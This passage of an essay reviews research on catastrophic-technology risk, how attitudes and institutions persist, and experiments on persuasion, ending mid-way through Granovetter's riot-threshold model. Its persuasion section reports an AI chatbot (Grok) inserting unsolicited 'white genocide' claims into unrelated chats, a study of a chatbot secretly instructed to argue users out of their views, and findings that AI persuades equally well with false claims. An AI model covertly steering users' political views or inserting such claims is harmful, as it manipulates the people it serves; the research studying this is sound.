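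Hanson also doubted the common claim in the technology industry that individuals were becoming more dangerous, because he had seen no data series that showed it for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do. This is a fair reason to doubt that the world was growing steadily more vulnerable up to 2018, but a weaker reason to doubt Bostrom's hypothesis, because a single discovery could break the pattern without any sign of it in past attacks.

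In *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok makes the more ambitious liberal objection that a global surveillance state would itself increase the risk of catastrophe. It would have to stay in power for centuries to do its job. At least 15 percent of the world's people would probably resent it, and killing them would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. Its rulers would have reason to forbid even harmless inventions that might strengthen a rival group, and would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for themselves.

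Tabarrok's best point is that a government able to solve a problem may not choose to. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country has them, because the farmers who benefit are better organized than the people who pay. A world government would have the same weakness and fewer competitors. Partial controls can also fail. If the United Nations banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies that wanted to use it to make fuel for power stations would probably obey and North Korea would not.

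When Tabarrok posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers complained that it overstated Bostrom's position. One pointed out that the world could have strong controls on particular technologies without a world government. Tabarrok accepts that moderate measures, such as monitoring nuclear weapons, can reduce risk. Jebari and Adler describe a proposal by the political scientist Daniel Deudney that answers part of his objection. Several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons. No single body would control them, so there would be less for a faction to capture.

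Tabarrok's remedy is faster progress. He thinks nearly every dangerous invention has an antidote, such as a vaccine for an engineered virus, and that faster invention would produce it sooner. But the antidote also has to be affordable and in use. In his example, stopping a virus that costs an attacker $5 per infection might require a vaccine that costs $1 per dose. Faster progress would also give legislatures and courts less time to adjust to each invention, and Ogburn found that they were decades late in adjusting even to factory machinery.

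### Surveillance and markets that protect people

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes Bostrom's worry seriously but is very reluctant to accept his remedy. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

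He is encouraged by how badly governments have designed surveillance so far. They have usually built it to benefit the regime, with little outside oversight, no competition, and no attempt to divide the work among groups with different motives. Changing any of these might prevent many abuses. He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about a typical citizen, yet such companies seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. This is only mildly reassuring because, as he says, Apple doesn't have the power of life and death over him. Bostrom has a similar idea, in which several independent parties must approve before the system operates and each official sees only the information they need.

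Neither offers a worked-out design. Cryptography could stop an official from reading a recording without permission, but a frightened parliament could still change the rules after an attack. Bostrom himself expects that if a few major cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Nielsen also wants to redesign markets. Companies undersupply safety because they bear its cost while everyone shares the benefit. He suggests that governments could tax AI companies for the harms their systems cause to others, and perhaps for the dangers they create. He also likes the idea of new financial instruments that reward people for providing protection. A tax would give thousands of companies a reason to look for safer methods without an official having to choose the methods for them. But it is much easier to tax a harm that has already happened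 than one that might happen only once and leave no government to collect the tax. A tax would also not deter the apocalyptic residual, who aren't trying to make money.

### Making people morally better by biological means

Some philosophers would rather change people than monitor them. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) defend a case they first made in 2008 for *moral bioenhancement*, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biological means to improve people's moral dispositions. They argue that humans evolved in small groups with simple tools and are poorly suited to technology that can affect the whole planet. They most want to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice.

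Their argument relies on the claim that harming is easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. A person needs many conditions to stay alive, and an attacker has to remove only one. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country, but they think a deliberate release of the virus could kill on a comparable scale much faster. If they are right, there is also less reason to expect Tabarrok's antidotes to work.

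They think moral education has achieved little since the time of Confucius and Socrates compared with technological progress, partly because people often know what is right and don't do it. As evidence that biology could help, they point out that identical twins have a similar sense of justice, and cite research suggesting that women are on average more empathetic than men. They propose making men in general more like the men whose levels of empathy and aggression are closer to women's. They admit that the techniques are not imminent and may take too long to develop.

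John Harris, a philosopher at Manchester, had attacked the 2008 version in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). His main objection comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that goodness has to be a choice, because "there is no virtue in doing what you must". In his view, a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would leave people safer but no longer good. He hopes he would not trade freedom for survival.

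Persson and Savulescu answer that the treatment would leave people as free as they are now, whichever theory of free will is true. If freedom is compatible with prior causes fully determining what people do, treated people would act on good reasons just as naturally virtuous people already do, and nobody thinks that such people lack freedom. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines a person's choices, no treatment could be completely effective, and people could still choose to do wrong. This answer is reasonable for people who choose the treatment but less convincing for those who don't, and in 2008 Persson and Savulescu had concluded that safe and effective enhancement should be compulsory. When Harris returned to the subject in *Moral Blindness* (2016), he was still arguing with them over whether anything that removed the possibility of choosing to be good could count as a moral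 enhancement.

Harris also doubts that any treatment could be precise enough. A drug that reduced strong aversions might reduce racism, but also the revulsion people ought to feel at torture. Later evidence partly supports this. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (2017), stimulation affects only particular capacities, and not always in the intended direction. Greater empathy, for example, may make people kinder to their own group but also make them retaliate more harshly against outsiders.

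Bostrom's arithmetic implies that a treatment that reached half of the people willing to use an easy weapon would lower the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. A much larger reduction would require reaching almost all of them, in every country, including those who hid or refused. That would take a government about as powerful as the one Bostrom describes, and a government that could find all these people could also watch them. Treating a few heads of state might do far more good, but nobody has explained how to make them accept it.

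### Moral progress without new biology

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people have already become much better in some respects while their biology stayed essentially the same. Their examples include the abolition of slavery, the extension of rights to women, and growing concern for animals. These changes came within a few centuries, too fast for genetic evolution to explain.

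They accept that evolution made people capable of hostility to outsiders, but they think it left people with a flexible capacity that develops according to circumstances, somewhat as a water flea grows a defensive helmet when it detects chemical traces of predators. People tend to keep their moral concern for their own group when other groups seem likely to bring violence or disease, or to take scarce resources. They can safely extend that concern to outsiders if institutions provide security, public health and peaceful trade. Institutions therefore change attitudes by changing the conditions in which people form them.

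Some of Persson and Savulescu's evidence fits this theory better than theirs. They cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same share of the population as wars in a typical tribal society. Biology cannot account for such a large difference over so short a time. They also mention that pilots, doctors and chefs are in a position to kill hundreds of people, and that laws and security measures discourage them from doing so. Persson and Savulescu reply that modern weapons make even a rare outbreak of violence intolerable. Buchanan and Powell's examples do little to answer this, because abolition required a change in majorities and governments, while protection from a weapon that almost anyone could use would require a change in almost everyone.

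The theory is more promising for relations between states, where a modest change in a few countries can matter a great deal. It is hard to test, because wealth, security and tolerance have often risen together and any of them could have helped cause the others. It also implies that progress is reversible. If fear of outsiders narrows people's moral concern, a frightening new weapon could make governments and voters more hostile just when they most need to cooperate.

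## Long-run data on how attitudes and institutions change and persist

In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against marriage between people of different races. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, dropped the question. A change this large fits Buchanan and Powell's view that moral attitudes can shift a great deal while human biology stays the same. But a national percentage can change either because people change their minds or because people with the old view die while young people with a different view grow up.

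Anyone who hopes to change attitudes needs to know which of these is happening, because generational replacement is slow. Suppose that each year 2 percent of adults die and the same number of young people come of age, and that 80 percent of the newcomers approve of something that only 30 percent of the dead approved of. National approval then rises by 0.02 × 50, or one percentage point a year. Even with such a large gap between generations, approval would take twenty years to rise from 30 to 50 percent.

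### Do adults change their minds?

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models of how attitudes change, using a part of the General Social Survey in which the same adults answered the same questions three times over four years. In the first model, people revise their last answer, so a change tends to last. In the second, each person has a settled view, and any departure from it reflects a passing mood or a mistake.

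The third interview can tell the two apart. Someone who really changed her mind between the first and second interviews should give her new answer again in the third. Someone who misheard the question once is about as likely to go back to the old answer as to repeat the new one. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted the third answer, *y*₃, from the first two:

E(*y*₃) = α + β[φ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)*y*₁].

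Here β measures how predictable people's answers are, and φ is the weight on the more recent of their two earlier answers. If φ is 0.5, both earlier answers predict the current one equally well, and there is no sign of lasting change. The closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence that people change their views and keep the new ones.

For most of the 183 items Kiley and Vaisey examined, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. Of 2,259 people asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all the changes had been noise, about 129 people would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1 percent, showed a lasting change. This estimate is a little too low, because people who had really changed their minds would not split evenly in the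 third interview. Allowing for that gives about 37 people, still under 2 percent.

About 40 percent of the items showed no evidence of lasting change, including many on race, gender and civil liberties. Where age made a difference, younger adults usually changed more. For example, answers on whether most people can be trusted showed no sign of lasting change after age 30. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a different method to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence that most views settle before adulthood.

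Changes in behavior were more likely to last than changes in private opinion. People who switched parties were more likely to stick with the change than people who moved from liberal to conservative, and people who started going to church tended to keep going. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that other people help sustain such changes, since a new churchgoer soon has friends who expect to see her on Sunday. If so, reformers may have more lasting influence when they can give people something to join than when they rely on argument alone.

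However, the method would miss a shift in which everybody in the country moved the same distance in the same direction, because α would absorb it and φ would not change. Four years is also a short time in an adult life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six much longer panels and argues that people keep adapting their attitudes after early adulthood, particularly after major life changes. So adults are probably less fixed than the four-year figures suggest, but there is little sign that many of them change their minds on most subjects in any given few years.

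### A fast case and a slow one

Same-sex marriage is the main exception. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of Americans in favor of legalizing it rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022, or about 1.7 points a year. With 2 percent of adults replaced each year, roughly half the adult population would have been new by 2022. Replacement alone could have produced the 44-point rise only if nearly all the newcomers were in favor and nearly all the people they replaced were against, so many adults must have changed their minds.

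In panel data, Kiley and Vaisey also found lasting change in people's answers to all six of the questions about gay rights they examined. Support for legalizing marijuana grew quickly in the same years, but they found that most of that change came from younger generations replacing older ones, so similar trends in opinion can have different causes.

Kiley and Vaisey had expected gay rights to be an exception because Barack Obama and other leading Democrats, and some Republicans, came out in favor of same-sex marriage during the study. Voters may have followed these politicians, but the politicians may also have been responding to polls. Activists, television writers and gay people talking to their own families may have changed minds in the same years, and we can't tell from the trend alone how much each contributed.

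Support for same-sex marriage has slipped since 2023 and stood at 65 percent in May 2026. Gallup finds that most of the decline was among Republicans, whose support fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent, while Democrats stayed at 87 percent. Some of the Republican decline may reflect changes in who identifies as Republican, but generational replacement could not have moved opinion so far in four years. The law has not changed with opinion. Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Supreme Court turned away a challenge to its 2015 decision legalizing same-sex marriage nationwide.

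Attitudes to old age have changed far less than attitudes to sexuality or race. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (Charlesworth and Banaji, 2022) covers more than 7.1 million tests that Americans took on a public website, Project Implicit, between 2007 and 2020. The test measures explicit bias by asking visitors which of two groups they prefer. It measures implicit bias by having them sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Those who pair "old" with "bad" faster than with "good", for example, are scored as having an implicit bias against old people. Implicit bias fell by 65 percent for sexuality and 26 percent for race. Explicit bias about age fell by 22 percent, but implicit bias about age hardly changed, with an average score of 0.44 in both 2007 and 2024.

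Forecasts based on these data showed implicit bias about sexuality falling by another 44 percent by the end of 2024. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, found that it rose by 9 percent instead, and that bias increased on all seven topics they measured. Some of the large percentage increases were small in absolute terms. Explicit racial bias rose by 79 percent, but only from −0.04 to −0.01 on a scale from −3 to 3, which left the average closer to neutral. Most of the reduction in bias about sexuality since 2007 remained.

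More worryingly, bias rose fastest among the young, who had previously led the decline. Their implicit score on sexuality rose from 0.02 to 0.07, while older people's rose from 0.26 to 0.27. The young were still much less biased, but relying on generational replacement means assuming that each new generation will at least keep the views of the one before.

Charlesworth and colleagues suspect that a series of social upheavals and hostile rhetoric from political leaders caused the reversal. Most of the implicit measures began to reverse in mid-2020, during a pandemic, mass protests and a US presidential campaign, so it is hard to isolate one cause. The respondents are also volunteers, two-thirds of them women, and different people take the tests each year. The researchers reweighted the data to hold the mix of age, sex, race, education and politics constant, but they could not adjust for what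 leads people to visit the site.

### How institutions change while appearing to stay the same

Institutions persist partly because of *path dependence*, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones because changing course becomes costly. Sweden's switch to right-hand driving, for example, became more expensive as the country built more infrastructure for driving on the left. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, developed a theory in which a policy also leads its beneficiaries to act in ways that make them value it more. For instance, a farmer who receives a subsidy for growing sugar buys machinery that is useless for anything else, and will then fight harder to keep the subsidy than he would have fought to get it. Coate and Morris show that this can leave a country with a series of policies that is worse for everyone than some alternative. The theory could also explain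 why a policy that a foreign lender demands for a few years sometimes becomes permanent.

Pearson (2014), in *Saying yes to taxes*, argues that the order of earlier policy decisions helped to determine whether voters in American states vetoed new taxes in the 1960s and early 1970s. Voters approved the taxes in five of the nine states studied and refused them in four. Pearson draws mainly on Oregon, Washington and Idaho.

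Persistence on paper can hide a lot of change. The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen describe four ways in which institutions change gradually:

- *Displacement*: people replace the old rules with new ones, as American states did when they substituted automatic compensation for negligence suits.
- *Layering*: they add new rules on top of the old. In the 1970s Congress left Social Security in place but created tax-favored private retirement accounts beside it.
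- *Drift*: they leave the rules alone while circumstances change. Congress kept the minimum wage at $5.15 an hour from 1997 to 2007, and inflation steadily cut its value.
- *Conversion*: they put the old rules to a new use. Congress passed the Sherman Act of 1890 mainly to break up business monopolies, and courts were soon applying it to striking unions.

In Mahoney and Thelen's account, which of these kinds of change reformers should try depends on how easily opponents can block reform and how much room officials have to interpret the rules. Where opponents have a strong veto, layering and drift are more likely than open replacement. Where officials have a lot of discretion, reformers may be able to convert an institution without changing its formal rules.

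Drift is the most relevant to new technology, because an invention can make a rule ineffective without anyone voting to repeal it. The courts Ogburn described, which still applied the law of the small workshop to factories, are a good example. Drift also means that opponents of a rule may only have to prevent others from updating it.

National constitutions written since 1789 have typically lasted only about 19 years, according to a study by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton. Those that were easier to amend, more detailed, and drafted with the involvement of more groups tended to last longer. The American constitution has lasted unusually long, so the evidence about lasting laws, much of which comes from the United States, may not apply elsewhere. Some rules also outlast the constitution they were written in, because the drafters of a new constitution often copy much of the old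 one.

### Traces of events centuries ago

Some economists argue that attitudes can outlive the events that formed them by centuries. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon matched answers to modern African surveys with estimates of how many people slave traders had taken from each ethnic group. Members of the groups that lost the most people trusted their relatives, neighbors and local governments less. One explanation is that people who could be kidnapped or sold by those around them learned to be suspicious and taught their children to be. *Spatial Correlation*, a set of lecture slides by Machielsen, lists several similar findings, including one that traces present-day views of women's roles to whether a people's ancestors farmed with the plow.

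If these findings are right, attitudes are much harder to change deliberately than the American surveys suggest. But the statistics behind many of them are shaky. Neighboring places resemble each other in many ways, so a thousand villages are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence. If trust declines from east to west across a continent, it will correlate with anything else that does the same, even if the two are unrelated. Milner and Solstad's study of technology had the same problem with years instead of places.

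*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) tested whether one simulated variable predicted another when both were pure noise, except that nearby points had similar values. Even when the similarity extended only a modest distance, the usual tests overstated the significance of the results by several orders of magnitude. Kelly's later paper, *Understanding Persistence*, applied three simple checks for geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

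According to *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, the standard corrections do not reliably prevent false results when the dependence between places is strong enough. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, propose a simpler test, in which researchers replace the historical event with random spatial noise and check whether the noise appears to explain the present as well as the event did.

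The slave trade may still have reduced trust. Traders took more people from some regions than from others, so correcting for geography may remove part of a real effect along with the false one. Kelly's findings also describe typical studies and may not apply to every one. Still, this literature is not good evidence that attitudes are nearly immovable. It is even less informative about whether people can improve attitudes on purpose, since the slave traders were not trying to change anyone's outlook.

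### What happens after a close vote

Oregon has an income tax, but neighboring Washington does not. In a 2023 paper, Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, traced the difference to choices the two states made nearly a century ago and asked whether policies usually persist this long.

Comparing how many passed and failed proposals from long ago are in force today would mix up the effect of the decision with the effect of public opinion. The proposals that passed were probably more popular to begin with, and a popular policy is likely to be in force later whatever happened in the first vote.

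Freitas-Groff's solution was to look only at American state referendums that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A proposal that gets 50.5 percent of the vote becomes law and one that gets 49.5 doesn't, even though the first is hardly more popular. Rain on election day or a badly worded ballot could account for the difference. If, across enough referendums, narrow wins and narrow losses are alike on average in everything except the result, any later gap between them must come from the result. This method, called a *regression discontinuity design*, is close to an experiment that decides which laws pass by tossing a coin.

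He traced the history of more than 800 policies put to such votes since 1900. Many of the narrow losers later passed, mostly in the first few years or decades, after which the gap between them and the narrow winners almost stopped closing. A century after the vote, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrow losers. So about 40 of every 100 policies that narrowly passed were in force a century later because of that vote. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) puts the effect at over 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years.

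Charities that evaluate political campaigns have often assumed that a victory brings a law forward by about five years. Zach Freitas-Groff of Stanford IRISS thinks that winning a close vote probably adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time a policy is in force, though that figure depends on extending the trend beyond the data. The result was similar for different subjects, for left-wing and right-wing proposals, and for important and trivial ones. He also found it in acts of Congress and in referendums abroad, where his samples were much smaller.

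He attributes this persistence to inattention. A referendum draws public attention to a question for one season, then people turn to other things, and few return to repeal a law or revive a defeated proposal. He found no evidence that voters came to favor policies once they were in force, or that policies built up their own support. That counts against the theory of Coate and Morris, at least for policies of this kind. It also means that persistence is no sign of merit, since inattention can keep a foolish law in force for a century, and many policies remain for reasons unrelated to what the electorate now wants.

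This is probably the best large-scale evidence for the third link in the argument, that people can change institutions on purpose. A majority made a decision, and that decision, rather than the trend in public opinion, accounts for the difference decades later. However, the comparison isolates the effect of winning a vote, which is not quite the same as the effect of campaigning. Campaigners who tip a vote that others have organized may gain less than those who take up a neglected cause, because the other organizers would have tried again after a defeat. A defeat is also more likely to be temporary when a proposal is well ahead in the polls. In Freitas-Groff's simulation of policies with more than 55 percent support, the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller.

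There are also reasons to expect rules on a transformative technology to persist less. The effect was weaker for policies that affected more people or attracted more news coverage, and a technology that is upending the economy will hold public attention longer than a dispute over county boundaries does. Where there was more room to bargain, as with taxes and acts of Congress, a defeated proposal often passed later in a weaker form. The same could happen with limits on AI, on which public opinion is only beginning to form. The 100-year figure also comes entirely from votes held by the early 1920s, in states that have had the same federal constitution ever since.

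Freitas-Groff counted a policy as persisting if it, or some version of it, was still in force, but he did not measure whether it still did what its supporters wanted. He suspects that policies may now last so long that technical change will make them obsolete before politicians repeal them. For example, a law written for one generation of machines could stop protecting people within a few years, even if it stayed in force for a century.

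## Experiments on changing attitudes, intentions and norms

Chance decided many of the close votes that Freitas-Groff studied. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who hears an argument or learns what their neighbors think. However, the people they can recruit seldom decide what happens to a powerful technology.

Because surveys use different scales, researchers often report an effect size, *d*. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. With a *d* of 0.1, the average person who received the message scores at about the 54th percentile of those who didn't, and with a *d* of 0.5, at about the 69th.

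### Ten minutes at the door

In December 2014, Miami-Dade County, Florida, passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Activists feared a backlash and went door to door to prevent one. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla turned the campaign into an experiment, which they reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). The 56 canvassers asked voters for their views and invited them to talk about a time when someone had judged them for being different. Then they encouraged the voters to relate that experience to those of transgender people. Each conversation took about ten minutes.

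Broockman and Kalla had the canvassers talk to a second group of voters about recycling, and compared only the 501 people in either group who came to the door, because people who open the door to a stranger may differ from those who don't. They measured attitudes in online surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit, so that voters would not feel they had to please the canvasser.

The voters who had talked about transgender people rated them about ten points higher on a 100-point scale of warmth. For comparison, Americans' average warmth toward gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference was still there three months later. Support for the law was also higher once the survey explained what "transgender" meant, and it stayed higher after voters watched an advertisement attacking such laws. Many people had been waiting for such a result because in 2015 the journal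 *Science* had retracted a similar study of canvassing on same-sex marriage after Broockman, Kalla and a colleague found irregularities in its data.

Later trials found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, canvassers who only gave arguments in favor of unauthorized immigrants had no detectable effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging, hostility fell (*d* = 0.08) for at least four months. The other two experiments, on attitudes toward transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04. Answers to warmth questions typically have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, so the ten-point effect in Miami corresponds to a *d* of perhaps 0.35, several times larger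 than the later effects.

Campaigners call this kind of conversation *deep canvassing*, and they have tried it on other subjects with mixed results. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), support for reducing jail populations was higher a week after the visit, but the effect did not hold up well after voters saw an opposing message, or after six months. In *Pounding the Pavement*, Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary canvassing campaign, in which canvassers argued against campaign finance reform but may have strengthened voters' support for it.

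Deep canvassing also takes a lot of labor, so researchers have tried to automate it. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, adapted the Miami scripts for a program that sends messages over social media. Their main estimates were positive, but dropout rates differed between groups, and under worst-case assumptions about this dropout they could not rule out an effect of zero. In *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, 1,108 American adults talked with a language model about either immigration or smartphones. Prejudice fell by a *d* of 0.12 among those who talked about immigration, and five weeks later it was still about 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. Attitudes changed most in conversations where the model told a concrete story about an immigrant, while purely informational exchanges had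 no such effect.

### Chatbots against debating champions

Information is much more persuasive when it concerns policy and the persuader can supply a lot of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far participants moved toward the persuader's side on average, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

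| Persuader | Number of people | Movement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers picked at random | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | | 13 to 14 |

The debaters lost to the AI even though they included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They also lost the coached round, for which they had studied transcripts of their earlier conversations and seen what the AI would have written in their place.

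The AI won by writing more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how much people's views changed.

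Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied to them (a correlation of 0.05). A government or company with a bad cause could therefore use this method about as well as a charity with a good one.

The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In a separate test with real money, the AI raised the amount people gave to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

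### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The participants in those conversations had agreed to take part for money, and the AI spent the whole conversation trying to change their minds. Outside studies, people mostly ask chatbots about other things. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and many people wondered what a company could do with a subtler approach.

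Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service to test whether covert persuasion changes people's political views. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to the service. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, some users of the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

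Eight weeks of covert argument moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that if a payment of $1,500 a month had been on the ballot, the covert argument would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but by the end only 60 percent had. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the topic saw more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.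 Although the effort was restrained, people in this group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

The tenfold gap probably overstates the long-run difference. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas some of the covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. If the conversation's effect faded over the following months as much as the effect of the AI's arguments did in Hackenburg's experiments, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05, not far from the covert figure.

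People seldom choose to discuss public issues with chatbots, which is an obstacle both for anyone who wants to use chatbots to improve public attitudes and for a company trying to manipulate them. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, were about elections or voting.

But a brief or small change in opinion can have lasting results if an institution records it at the right moment. A shift of one percentage point that lasted only until people voted would have reversed some of the referendums Freitas-Groff studied, and many of those results were still in force decades later.

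### Talking without a side to win

In deliberation experiments, organizers bring people together to discuss a question without steering them to an answer. In September 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues invited more than 500 randomly selected American voters to spend a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other national issues in small groups with balanced briefing papers. A control group stayed at home and answered the same surveys. About a year later the two groups still differed in how they intended to vote and how they voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, which suggests the weekend changed what people paid attention to as well as their opinions. The event was expensive for the number of people it reached.

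Software might make such conversations cheaper to run. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), pairs of people discussed gun policy anonymously online, and in some pairs an AI system suggested more considerate ways for one partner to phrase a message before sending it. The suggestions improved the conversations and made people less hostile to the other side, but did not change their views on gun policy. That is a failure if the aim is to win support for a particular rule, but lower hostility could still help rivals who disagree about a rule to negotiate one.

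### From deciding to doing

Intentions are closer to action than attitudes are, but changing people's intentions still changes their behavior by a smaller amount. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing what people intended to do. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36. The typical treated person rose from the 50th percentile to the 75th for intending to act, but only to the 64th for acting.

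Even this may overstate the effect of intentions. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, point out that the same review included 15 experiments that failed to change intentions but still changed behavior by 0.20. The treatments must have worked partly in other ways, for example by making people more confident that they could carry out the behavior. If behavior would have changed by 0.20 without any change in intentions, changing intentions added only about 0.16, although the two sets of experiments probably differed in other ways too.

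The gap varies with the behavior. In 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 and exercise by 0.15. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, a review by Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, found a smaller gap for attitudes, with 87 treatments changing attitudes by an average of 0.47 and behavior by 0.38.

People are more likely to carry out an intention if it stays the same over time. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behavior was 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions wavered. Intentions also predict behavior less well when the goal is difficult or conflicts with another goal. Attempts to get people to do more of something were more successful than attempts to get them to do less. That is discouraging for efforts to persuade people to refrain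 from something they have a strong incentive to do, though the evidence is about snacking and may not apply to weapons.

Changing minds and producing action may also require different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems talked to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to another website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

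Across 15 combinations of model and approach, the AI's effect on people's attitudes was almost uncorrelated with its effect on whether they signed (correlation 0.05). Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but in the second study it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

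Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already did. So a reformer may get quicker results by looking for people who agree but have done nothing, which was true of most British opponents of slavery for much of the eighteenth century. But signing a petition takes about a minute, and it is much harder to get supporters to act when the action demands more of them.

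### How a crowd tips

Norms add a complication because what each person does depends on what others do. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much one person can affect what a group does. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each.

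The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins in. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join.

More generally, let *F*(*x*) be the number of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If *x* people are rioting, *F*(*x*) people will be rioting at the next step, and the process stops when

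*F*(*x*) = *x*.

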